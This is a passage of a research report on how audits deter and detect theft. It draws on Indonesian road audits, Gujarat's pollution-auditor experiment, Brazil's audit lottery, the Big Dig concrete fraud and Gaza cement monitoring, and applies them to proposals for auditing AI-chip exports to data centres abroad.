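The logarithm is useful because nobody knows the normal loss exactly. If engineers really recover only 80% of the rock, the road in the example used 90 cubic metres and the missing share falls from 20% to 10%, so a modest calibration error can double the apparent theft. Suppose a second village also reports 100 cubic metres and the engineers measure 80. The gap between the two villages is log(80/72), or about 0.105, whatever the recovery rate, because the same correction applies to both and cancels out. The cancellation is only approximate when several materials are added together,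 but comparisons between groups of villages are still much more reliable than the estimated level of missing materials in any one group. J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption* (2008), a summary from the MIT research centre to which Olken belongs, makes the same distinction between comparisons and levels.

The test roads also showed that the programme's engineers budgeted for too much labour. Their standards apparently dated from a 1970s workfare scheme, and workers on the test roads were between 50% and 700% faster, depending on the task. A wage bill could therefore be heavily inflated and still pass a check against the official standard. Olken instead used the test-road speeds, reduced by 20% to allow for breaks and for people working faster when watched.

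### What the threat of an audit changed

Across all the villages, about 24% of spending on the main road items was missing. Olken's estimates below show that the audits reduced this share.

| | Road only | Road and ancillary works |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, without the extra audits | 27.7% | 29.1% |
| Missing, with certain audit | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Effect of audits, in percentage points | −8.5 (p = 0.058) | −9.1 (p = 0.034) |
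| Effect, allowing for differences between engineering teams | −7.6 (p = 0.039) | −8.6 (p = 0.022) |
| Effect, comparing only within strata | −4.8 (p = 0.123) | −9.0 (p = 0.008) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the audits had no effect. The p-value for the headline result, which covers the road alone, is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Including ancillary works, such as culverts and retaining walls, adds villages to the sample and gives stronger evidence of an effect.

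The weakest estimate compares villages only within strata, the groups of similar subdistricts within which Olken drew lots to assign audits. In 13 of the 50 strata, the villages that remained in the data either all had audits or all lacked them. These strata effectively drop out of the estimate, and leaving them out of the simple comparison gives a similarly small effect. Olken settles on a reduction of about eight percentage points. That seems fair, but the data for the road alone are also compatible with a reduction half as large.

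The effect also holds in other analyses. Olken's supplementary tables to *Monitoring Corruption* (2006) compare medians, which a few extreme villages cannot distort, and show that missing spending fell by 7.4 points for the road and 10.8 with ancillary works. The tables also give results that exclude the villages BPKP audited during construction. The remaining audit villages had seen no auditor before the engineers came, yet their missing road spending was the same 19.2%. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have produced the effect without any auditor correcting anything.

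Almost all of the missing money came from overstated quantities. In villages without the extra audits, reported prices were about 2% below the prices the surveyors found, while reported quantities were roughly 28% above the estimated ones. The audits reduced the gap in quantities by about seven percentage points but had no effect on prices. Anyone can check the price of sand or rock with a few phone calls, but few people can tell how much a truck carried once it has tipped out its load.

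The three-way match would miss such theft whenever the supplier and a committee member both vouched for the full quantity. An auditor who checked the invoice against market prices would also find nothing wrong.

Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, found the same blind spot among villagers, who were more suspicious where the committee had marked up prices but not where it had inflated quantities. A 10% increase in missing spending was associated with only a 0.8% increase in the probability that a villager believed there was any corruption in the project. Olken suggests that officials hid their theft in ways villagers couldn't notice, and that monitoring needs specialists who can detect more than one method.

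Better builders or tidier accounts might instead explain the smaller gap. Better builders should also have improved features of the road that cost little to get right, such as its compactness and the shape of its rocks, but these did not change. Tidier accounts also explain little. Relative to the original budgets, estimated actual spending was about 6% higher in audited villages, while reported spending was only about 1% higher. We would expect this pattern if more of the money reached the road, though neither difference is statistically significant.

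These figures are averages over hundreds of roads, and the measurement of any one road is much less certain. The standard deviation of missing road spending was 34 percentage points, more than the average. If the figures followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the villages would appear to have put more into their roads than they reported, which must be largely measurement error. An investigator examining a single building can't average out such errors across many sites, and would need more samples and a calibration specific to the site.

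### Good files, poor evidence

BPKP's auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited. Most of the problems were procedural.

| Finding | Share of the 283 audited villages |
|---|---|
| Any problem with administration | 80% |
| Any problem with physical construction | 58% |
| Daily spending ledger not kept as required | 50% |
| Tendering procedure not followed | 38% |
| Poor documentation of materials received | 28% |
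| Too few receipts for spending | 17% |
| Poor documentation of labour payments | 4% |

In one village the auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. The committee may have stolen the cement, or used it and lost the receipt, so the finding was embarrassing but of little use to a prosecutor. Wages show the limits of paperwork even more clearly. Only 4% of villages had poor records of labour payments, yet the engineers estimated that about 23% of spending on unskilled labour was missing in the audited villages.

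Even so, the auditors' paperwork scores predicted missing expenditures. The auditors rated a long checklist of items as satisfactory, deficient or very deficient, and Olken compared their average scores with the engineers' estimates for the same villages. Where the paperwork score was one standard deviation better, missing expenditures were 5.5 percentage points lower. The score for physical construction agreed to some extent with the engineers' own ratings of the road's quality but did not predict missing expenditures, perhaps because a road can look sound with too little rock in it.

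An agency can therefore reasonably use sloppy records to decide where to send its engineers, but they are weak evidence against any particular person. The correlation also might not last if officials learned that auditors were using it, because keeping neat records is much easier than giving up the money.

Officials may also have profited by giving jobs to relatives. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These are large differences, given that the average for all households was 30%. BPKP did not check who worked on the project. Olken found no similar increase in jobs for other well-connected villagers, which one would expect if officials under scrutiny had hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Relatives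 of officials were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken considers this only suggestive evidence of nepotism. The missing-expenditures measure would not detect it, because wages paid to a relative who does the work are not missing from the accounts.

### What the villagers could catch

The invitations raised the number of villagers from outside the elite at a meeting from 16 to 29, and in villages with comment forms, villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But total missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

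Invitations reduced missing spending on wages but not on materials. About 37% of reported spending on unskilled labour was missing in villages without invitations, against 18% where Olken's team sent invitations alone. The estimated reduction is between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. For materials, the missing share was 21% without invitations and 22% with them. Materials made up 68% of road spending and unskilled labour 20%, so the gain on wages hardly affected the total.

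Olken's explanation is that a worker who learns that the committee billed for his unpaid labour can demand the money. But if he exposes a thin layer of rock, he confronts the village elite for a benefit he shares with 2,500 others. The wage effect was smaller where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings. This fits the explanation, though Olken calls the evidence speculative. On a large building site, too, an unpaid subcontractor will usually complain unprompted, but missing steel hurts the owner, who may be on another continent.

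The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. When schoolchildren took them home, missing expenditures fell by five to nine points, though not all versions of this estimate are statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, there was no reduction, and the completed forms were more favourable to the project, apparently because the heads had given them to friends. A company that asks its site manager to choose which workers an auditor interviews can expect similar results.

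The two kinds of monitoring may also have interfered with each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data, separating villages with audits from those without. With neither audits nor invitations, 30.3% of road spending was missing. This fell to 19.2% with audits alone, and to 21.2% with invitations or forms sent through schools. With both, it was 20.1%, no better than with audits alone. The invitations also did less to get people to raise problems at meetings in audited villages. Gonzalez and colleagues think villagers saw little point in speaking up when an auditor was coming anyway.

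The published version, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2025), puts the loss of effect in audited villages at more than 90%. This result comes from a small subgroup, the villages where schools distributed the comment forms. When Olken tested for interference across all the villages, the estimates for road spending pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rule out chance. The reanalysis is still a good reason not to assume that a tip line and an audit will each catch as much when used together as when used alone.

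### Why a fifth was still missing

When an audit is certain, the deterrence condition depends only on the chance of usable proof and the size of the penalty, and both were low. Few if any of BPKP's audits produced enough evidence for a prosecution, and Indonesian prosecutors rarely pursued village officials anyway. An official who was caught typically had to return the money in public and might also lose the next election. In an earlier version of the study, missing spending in audited villages fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken did not randomize election dates, so those villages may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the same audits would have deterred more theft with heavier penalties.

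Bribery is another possible reason. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that many considered BPKP corrupt. But the auditors' scores matched the engineers' results, so at most some auditors changed their findings for bribes.

Some of the 19.2% still missing when an audit was certain may not be theft, so the figure shouldn't be read as a measured theft rate. Counting sand and gravel together, to allow for gravel that slipped down into the sand, lowers the average missing share from 24% to 22%. If committees wasted more material than Olken's own team did on the test roads, the true level of theft would be lower still.

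The audits nevertheless saved more than they cost. Olken estimates that each audit cost $335 directly and reduced theft by $468 per village. After counting the villagers' time, the cost of raising taxes, the officials' lost income and the longer life of a thicker road, he estimates a net benefit of about $245. He also suggests that auditing a quarter or a half of the villages might have achieved most of the effect for much less money, but the experiment did not test this.

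### Applying the method to larger sites

Some villages have no usable measurement, so the estimates for the road alone cover 477 of the 608 villages, and those that include ancillary works cover 538. In some cases the surveyors went to the wrong road, or the village had reported the road's costs together with those of a school. A few villages had covered the road with asphalt and refused to let the engineers break it. The missing measurements were unrelated to the lotteries, so they should not bias the comparison between audited and other villages. They could bias the average level, since a committee that is hiding diversion has more reason to refuse an inspection. A data-centre owner who wants the right to take cores should write it into the building contract, because a contractor will be reluctant to let anyone drill into a finished slab.

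The villages used no contractors, which made it easier to calculate how much money was missing. A contractor's price includes overheads and profit, and under a fixed-price contract the developer owes the agreed sum even if the work costs less than expected. The difference between that sum and the cost of the materials is therefore not missing money. An inspector can still compare quantities. If the contract specifies a slab 60 cm thick and the cores measure 45 cm, the developer has not received what it paid for, whatever the contractor's margin. Sand, rock, gravel and unskilled labour made up 90% of the spending on the roads, whereas much of a data centre's budget goes on equipment such as transformers and chillers, which an inspector can count without digging.

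The engineers' survey was far more intensive than an ordinary audit. It involved ten holes per road, a local price survey, five interviews with workers and four purpose-built roads, whereas BPKP's visits during construction lasted two days. The eight-point reduction is therefore the effect of threatening an ordinary audit, as measured by a much better survey. Nobody knows how much less the committees would have stolen if they had expected the engineers. Core sampling would have raised the chance of detecting missing rock, but someone would still have had to prove who took it.

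The experiment also covered only one round of construction. Auditors who keep returning to the same sites get to know the people there, which makes bribes easier to arrange. Olken therefore suggests that agencies might rotate auditors often, or carry out fewer audits and impose heavier penalties.

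## Experiments on random audits and on who pays the auditor

BIS has too few staff to visit many data centres. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In March 2026 Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of IAPS, a think tank, proposed that private auditors do much of the checking instead. No such system exists yet for chips, but economists have studied similar audits of polluting factories in India and of local governments in Brazil.

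### The accredited-auditor proposal

Under the proposal, a company that imports AI chips would have to hire an auditor from a list of firms accredited by BIS. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to BIS. IAPS suggests that the large accountancy firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, manufacturers and new specialist firms could compete for the work.

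BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or waive the licence for buyers who use an approved auditor. It could apply such terms to more sales because of the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

In a typical inspection, the auditor would visit a data centre, compare the number of servers with the expected number and examine a few at random. IAPS estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided auditors visit the larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price, which is roughly $3,000 a visit.

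A calculation shows what such a figure requires. If visits are random and a site gets three every six months on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting none in that time. At that rate, 420 visits would cover 140 sites of equal size, each with about 7,000 chips. The estimate therefore suits large data centres much better than customers with a few dozen servers. It also holds only if an auditor who reaches the right site finds the diversion and reports it.

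### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a similar system since 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict because the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off an auditor who files a false report, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

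Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit at a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them in textiles. They drew lots to put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

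- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

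The colleges never audited these factories, so they had no clients to please. Late in the second year, they also repeated measurements at a sample of the factories that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The first column of the table shows what those auditors had been hiding. The percentages are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Factory hires the auditor | New rules |
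|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations the auditors left out | about 65% | about 14% |

Auditors hired by the factories passed about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit. They reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for dust in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention.

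Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the rules did not work by attracting more honest people.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. More accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of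 cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take a higher fee and keep reporting as before. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

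### Brazil's audit lottery

In Brazil the auditors work for the federal government, and the people they audit can go to prison or lose their right to stand for office. Since 2003 the comptroller's office, the CGU, has chosen municipalities to audit by public lottery. It had carried out 2,241 audits by February 2015. For each municipality, the CGU's headquarters draws a random sample of federally funded projects from the previous three or four years. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spends a week or two checking the accounts and whether the schools and clinics on record exist. The auditors earn high salaries, work in teams and cannot choose which projects to audit, which makes them harder to bribe. The CGU publishes their report and sends it to the police and prosecutors.

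Some municipalities came up in the lottery more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used this to measure the lasting effect of an audit. Among municipalities that the CGU audited between July 2006 and March 2013, they compared those that had been audited before with those that had not. Corruption, measured by the number of irregularities that the CGU classed as moderate or severe, was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, the same figure as in the journal version (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018). Ordinary mismanagement did not fall. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better or had less federal money to steal, and found no support for either explanation.

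The modest 8% reduction understates the programme's total effect. Municipalities in both groups faced the same risk of a future audit, so the comparison measures only the additional effect of a past audit. Some of the effect also spread to places the auditors had not visited. An extra audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% where local media could report the news.

Another Brazilian experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, tested the effect of threatening an audit. As Avis and colleagues describe it, the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. Olken's Indonesian audits reduced missing spending by roughly 30%, but those audits were certain to happen. The two studies measured different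 things, so the comparison is loose, but it supports Olken's suggestion that auditing only some sites might be enough.

Such effects may not last where officials can predict the audits. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the effect disappeared in later rounds. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazilian mayors, by contrast, cannot predict audits assigned by lottery.

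Legal penalties seem to explain most of the Brazilian result. A past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction for misconduct, by 20%. To find out whether the threat of legal action was what deterred mayors, Avis and colleagues built a model in which audits could also work by helping voters remove corrupt mayors, making mayors fear the next election, or attracting better candidates. They attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to the fear of legal penalties. The 20% figure is more reliable because it comes from comparing municipalities chosen by lot, while the 72% also depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors judge their risk.

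### Who should choose the chip auditor?

Both studies support random inspections backed by real penalties, which IAPS also wants. The Gujarat experiment is a strong warning against letting the importer choose the auditor. An importer that plans to divert chips will look for the firm on the list least likely to check carefully, and an honest one has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest audit. IAPS expects competition to produce cheaper methods of detection, but in Gujarat competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

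Suppose chip auditors concealed as many violations as the ordinary auditors in Gujarat. If each site kept the same auditor for all its visits, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to about a third, and more visits would not raise it.

Large international firms may behave better than a small auditor in Surat, since they have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have a stronger incentive to protect their reputations, but they think recent American experience shows that this incentive is not enough without oversight. One example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

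Chip companies could instead send their own staff. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand found auditors to check its suppliers' working conditions, and the brand's own employees recorded more violations. But a clothing brand has reason to worry about scandals at its suppliers, while a chip company earns money from the customers it would be investigating. Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025) reports that a Senate inquiry found some large chipmakers do not routinely audit their distributors.

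The IAPS proposal relies on BIS to keep the auditors honest. Approving audit plans helps, but an auditor could make every planned visit and still file a false report. In a follow-up to the proposal, Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to upload photographs of the equipment, with the time and place recorded, to a BIS database. This would make it harder to invent a visit, though a photograph cannot show whether a server works. BIS also has trouble supervising its own inspections. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had not ensured its data on end-use checks were complete, and that inspectors had not submitted evidence to their supervisors for review (Commerce OIG, 2026).

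A better system would copy the Gujarat experiment. BIS would assign auditors at random, a common fund would pay them, and a second firm that never does ordinary audits would repeat a fifth of the visits. On IAPS's figures, this means about 170 repeat visits a year per million chips. At $3,000 each, they would add roughly $500,000 and bring the total cost to 0.006% of the chips' purchase price, so cost is not much of an objection. Getting the industry to pay into a common fund might be harder. The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

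Repeat visits would also limit the auditors' freedom to choose their methods. In Gujarat, the colleges could check an auditor's reading because both had measured the same pollutants in the same place by the same procedure. But IAPS wants auditors to be free to innovate, and NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns that scripted, uniform audits miss diversion. BIS could require one standard task, such as locating and switching on servers it has picked at random, and leave the rest of the inspection to the auditor.

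This matters more for chips than for pollution, because false reports about chips would be harder to spot in the data. The false reports in Gujarat were detectable because so many readings were just under the limit. An auditor who falsely reports that all 2,000 servers are present files the same report as an honest auditor at a site where none are missing. BIS might look for audit firms that never find even a clerical error, but dishonest auditors could easily learn to report a few.

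### Auditing a data hall abroad

A data-centre operator can move servers in the days between two visits, unlike a Gujarati factory, which cannot move its chimney before the second measurement. The second inspector would have to arrive quickly and unannounced, and would need to know whom to trust on arrival. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection.

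The inspector also needs access to the site, which Avellar and Grunewald warn may be impractical at a foreign company without a formal agreement between governments. A licence condition could solve part of the problem by requiring the importer to agree to inspections, including the repeat visits, before it could buy. But if the importer resells the servers, the new owner may not have agreed to inspections, so the importer would have to remain responsible for access.

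Auditors would also be under more pressure to take bribes. A visit would earn the auditor about $3,000, while one diverted server can be worth more than $500,000, so a smuggler could easily afford to offer many times the fee. Random assignment makes a bribe harder to arrange in advance, but the main deterrent would have to be the threat of losing accreditation and all future work. Sending auditors in teams, as Brazil does, would also help.

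Penalties for the importer may be the weakest part. Gujarat's regulator can order a factory's electricity cut off, and about a tenth of the factories in the study had lost a utility connection in the year before the study began. Brazil's auditors report to domestic prosecutors, who can charge a mayor. BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but it can refuse to license further chips. Losing access to chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that expects to buy every new generation, but it would hardly deter a front company set up for a single shipment. BIS would therefore do better to vet such a buyer before the sale than to rely on an audit afterwards.

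## Forensic investigations of diverted construction materials

The studies in Indonesia, India and Brazil measured how audits change behaviour across hundreds of sites. Investigations of single projects can explain how a fraud survives years of routine checks and how it is eventually discovered. The evidence on this is better for construction than for computing, partly because courts and auditors have published so much about construction, and partly because the finished structure can usually still be examined.

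### Boston's concrete tickets

Between 1991 and 2007, Massachusetts replaced an elevated motorway through the centre of Boston with a tunnel. The Central Artery/Tunnel project, usually called the Big Dig, cost about $14 billion and used about 4.2 million cubic yards of concrete. One supplier, Aggregate Industries, provided 60% of the concrete. In the mid-1990s, Aggregate began supplying the project with concrete left over from other jobs, which it topped up with fresh concrete and described on paper as entirely fresh. *US v. Prosperi* (Lipez, 2012), the appeal court's opinion on the sentences of two of the company's managers, explains how Aggregate did this.

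The false document was the batch ticket, which a recorder at the concrete plant printed for every load. The ticket showed the recipe (called the mix design), the quantity, and the date and time of mixing. Drivers gave the tickets to inspectors on site, who could then check that the right mix had arrived in time. Concrete begins to set soon after mixing, so the contracts generally required it to be in place within 90 minutes and prohibited adding water once it was in the truck. They also required an automatic plant that followed a set mix design.

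The supplier controlled the machine that printed the tickets, so it could falsify them, although being machine-printed made them look reliable. Aggregate's staff ran the batching computer in its demonstration mode, typed in the mix the contract required, and printed a ticket for a load the plant had never mixed. They also changed the computer's clock to make old concrete look newer. When inspectors visited the plant, the staff warned the dispatchers, who held back the leftover loads.

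Physical tests didn't expose the fraud either. According to ENR's *Six Charged for Big Dig Concrete Fraud*, a trade-press report on the 2006 indictment, the project tested about 120,000 sample cylinders of concrete at 7, 28 and 56 days, and fewer than 0.5% failed. A truck carried about ten cubic yards, so if each sampled load filled three cylinders, one for each age, the testers sampled about one load in ten. At that rate they probably tested several hundred bad loads, so the sample was easily large enough, but the test could seldom tell topped-up concrete from fresh.

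The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Quality of Construction, Central Artery/Third Harbor Tunnel* (1996) warned, when the project was only about a fifth complete, that its testing laboratory lacked independence. The laboratory reported to the same manager as the site engineers, who sometimes disregarded its results. The final file on one tunnel contract lacked 488 concrete test reports. Even so, the auditors concluded from the results they saw that the concrete on two contracts basically met the specification. They could not watch the testing because little concrete was poured that winter. The fraud was only just beginning, so there may have been little to find, but the auditors were also relying on results from the system they had criticised.

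The same audit describes a defect that digging did expose. A contractor had to coat the outside of a tunnel with waterproofing averaging 180 thousandths of an inch thick. After water seeped through one wall, the laboratory measured the coating at 14 points and found none thicker than 130 thousandths. Engineers then had a pit dug beside a buried section, but it reached only halfway down the wall and was inconclusive. A second pit, dug to the full depth, showed that much of the wall had an uneven coating or none at all. The first pit cost about $7,000 and the second $112,000. If the owner had stopped after the first pit, the inspection could have been recorded as finding nothing wrong.

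A whistleblower exposed the concrete fraud and, according to Construction Equipment Guide, filed a lawsuit in May 2005. State police searched Aggregate's premises that summer, about nine years after the practice began. Investigators obtained logs in which dispatchers had recorded every load of leftover concrete. Managers had received these logs daily, because the company needed to know what its trucks were carrying even while it deceived inspectors.

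The logs listed 2,638 such loads sent to the Big Dig between 1999 and 2004. Investigators had no earlier logs, so the government estimated a total of about 5,300. Lipez puts that total at about 1% of Aggregate's concrete for the project and 0.6% of all the concrete used. But at ten cubic yards a load, those percentages fit the 2,638 logged loads, and the percentages for the estimated total would be about twice as high. Some other loads lacked fly ash, an ingredient that protects concrete against road salt, and nobody knows how many. A material balance would not have detected any of this, because the full volume of concrete arrived.

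The company's private log contradicted the tickets, but the physical evidence was ambiguous even when investigators knew where to look. The government commissioned independent tests of the sections it believed contained the bad concrete, and those sections met or exceeded the standards for strength and permeability. The testing firm still thought that Aggregate's practices could seriously reduce the concrete's durability. An expert witness for the government also predicted early deterioration, but he relied on tests of concrete made to imitate the bad loads, not on samples from the tunnels. The trial judge considered a future failure speculative and unlikely.

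Aggregate agreed to plead guilty in July 2007 to conspiring to defraud the government. *Big Dig Contractor to Plead Guilty and Make $50 Million in Cash* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, 2007) lists the main terms: the company would pay $50 million, provide up to $75 million of insurance over 30 years for repairs to the defective concrete, spend $500,000 on testing, and pay for an independent monitor under the government's control. Concrete Products (2007) reports that most of the settlement was to go into an account for the project's long-term maintenance.

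The government valued the bad concrete, some of which went to other public projects, at $5.2 million, based on about 64,000 cubic yards at $80.90 each. The company therefore paid almost ten times the price of the concrete. If we take that price as its gain, the penalty would deter a company that thought its chance of being caught was more than about one in ten.

*Employees of Big Dig Contractor Convicted of Fraud* (2009), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, reports that a jury convicted four of the managers and two others pleaded guilty. Sentencing guidelines recommended 87 to 108 months in prison for the two most senior. They received six months of home monitoring, three years' probation, 1,000 hours of community service and modest fines. The appeal court upheld these sentences, partly because the loss was hard to measure, the tests had found no need for repairs,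 and the managers had not profited personally. Uncertain physical evidence can thus reduce the penalty even when the proof of lying is overwhelming.

The firms that were supposed to catch such problems paid far more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bechtel Infrastructure Corp., Pb Americas Inc., and Consultants Agree to Pay* (2008) reports that the project's managers and several design consultants settled for $458 million. The allegations against the managers included inadequate quality assurance across the whole project, of which the concrete was a small part.

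### Gaza's registered cement

Monitors in Gaza had to find out where genuine cement went after a legitimate sale, unlike Boston's inspectors, who needed to know what was in the truck. Israel classes cement and steel reinforcing bars as "dual use" because armed groups can use them to build tunnels, and in 2007 it imposed a sweeping ban on private cement imports. After the war of 2014, which damaged or destroyed 171,000 homes, the United Nations brokered the Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism, an agreement between Israel and the Palestinian government that let cement in under supervision.

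Under the Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism, a household had to have its damage assessed and its name registered before it received a coupon to buy a set quantity of material from an approved warehouse. UNOPS's *Supporting the Gaza Reconstruction Mechanism* (2015) describes the scheme's monitoring unit, whose engineers, quantity surveyors and stock monitors entered their findings in a central database. NPR later reported from one warehouse that monitors came unannounced a few times a month to count the bricks and review security footage.

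These checks allowed monitors to draw up a material balance for the warehouses. By mid-December 2014, vendors had imported over 22,000 tons of construction material and individuals had bought over 17,000, according to the *Security Council Briefing* (2014) from UNSCO, the office of the UN's envoy for the Middle East peace process. About 5,000 tons should therefore still have been in stock, which a monitor could check by counting what was there.

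But the balance tracked cement only up to its sale to a registered household. That same month The Guardian reported seeing people resell cement a few feet from the warehouse doors, within minutes of collecting it, at up to four times the price. It also reported allegations that officials took bribes to issue coupons for more than a household needed. In either case, the warehouse's stock would still have matched its sales. In August 2015, Radi's *Cement Black Market… Destroying Gaza's Reconstruction Opportunities* included screenshots of merchants advertising cement on Facebook above the official price.

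About two months after the first deliveries, reporters discovered the resale by standing outside and watching. They could not tell where the cement went next. A family might sell spare sacks to a neighbour building an extra room, or to a middleman supplying an armed group. Both sales broke the rules, but Israel feared only the second kind.

On 3 April 2016 Israel suspended private cement imports into Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel suspends cement deliveries to Gaza's private sector* reports that COGAT, the Israeli agency that controls the crossings, accused Imad al-Baz of diverting deliveries. Al-Baz was deputy director of the economy ministry run by Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Hamas official denies stealing cement, warns of 'explosion'* reports his denial. Later that month Israel announced that it had found a tunnel from Gaza into its territory,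 the first since the 2014 war. It found another in early May.

The largest estimate of diversion came from Dore Gold, the head of Israel's foreign ministry. Lazaroff (2016), in *Israel*, quotes his claim, which he attributed to Israel's own investigations, that only five or six of every 100 sacks of cement reached civilians. This is hard to reconcile with the UN's numbers. *Cement imports resume to the private sector in Gaza* (2016), by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, puts imports under the mechanism at over 680,000 tonnes. On Gold's figure, about 34,000 to 41,000 tonnes of that reached civilians. Yet some 10,250 households had bought materials to build, finish or rebuild a house, and even at five tonnes each, a deliberately low guess, they would have needed over 51,000 tonnes. Another 101,000 households had bought materials for repairs, and there were also hundreds of larger projects.

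Some of those households surely resold part of what they bought, so the comparison is not conclusive. But agencies could also point to finished buildings. By the end of April 2016, internationally funded programmes had rebuilt or repaired 4,065 of the roughly 18,000 homes that the war had destroyed or severely damaged. Gold's estimate therefore looks too high. The true amount of leakage is still unknown, because the UN's figures cover what households bought, not how much cement they used in building.

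The tunnels are also weak evidence of how much material was diverted. A tunnel shows that its builders obtained materials, but not when or by which route. The UN envoy nonetheless accused those who profit from diverting materials of "stealing from their own people" in UNSCO's *Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator* (2016). The UN also reviewed the accusation and added monitors at the border crossing, and Israel lifted the suspension on 23 May. UNSCO's *Report to the Ad Hoc Liaison Committee* (2016), published that September, describes the review but does not estimate how much cement had gone missing.

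An opinion article in The New Arab critical of the suspension offered another explanation for the ministry's involvement. It argued that officials had demanded lists of buyers, quantities and prices because they were trying to control the black market. The article reports that a ton of cement cost 3,000 shekels by the second week of April, up from an original 540.

There is good evidence that the restrictions slowed rebuilding. After the suspension, Israel limited deliveries to 90 trucks a day, whereas up to 120 had sometimes entered before. OCHA reported a backlog of 577,000 tons and more than 10,000 families still displaced. Private imports had averaged 75,000 tonnes a month before the suspension (OCHA, 2016), so the backlog equalled almost eight months of supply. UNSCO found that approval for lime, which builders use in plaster, could take from 6 to 265 days. Oxfam's *Treading water* concluded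 that the recovery of Gaza's water system was still hampered two and a half years after the war.

But the mechanism was a large improvement on the ban that preceded it. UNSCO's *Report to the Ad Hoc Liaison Committee* (April 2016) notes that the average approval time for construction projects fell from 12 months in 2010–2014 to 37 days in early 2016. Other problems, such as disputed property titles and unpaid donor pledges, caused some of the delay. The mechanism was probably still slower than open trade, and some materials were diverted, though nobody publicly measured how much.

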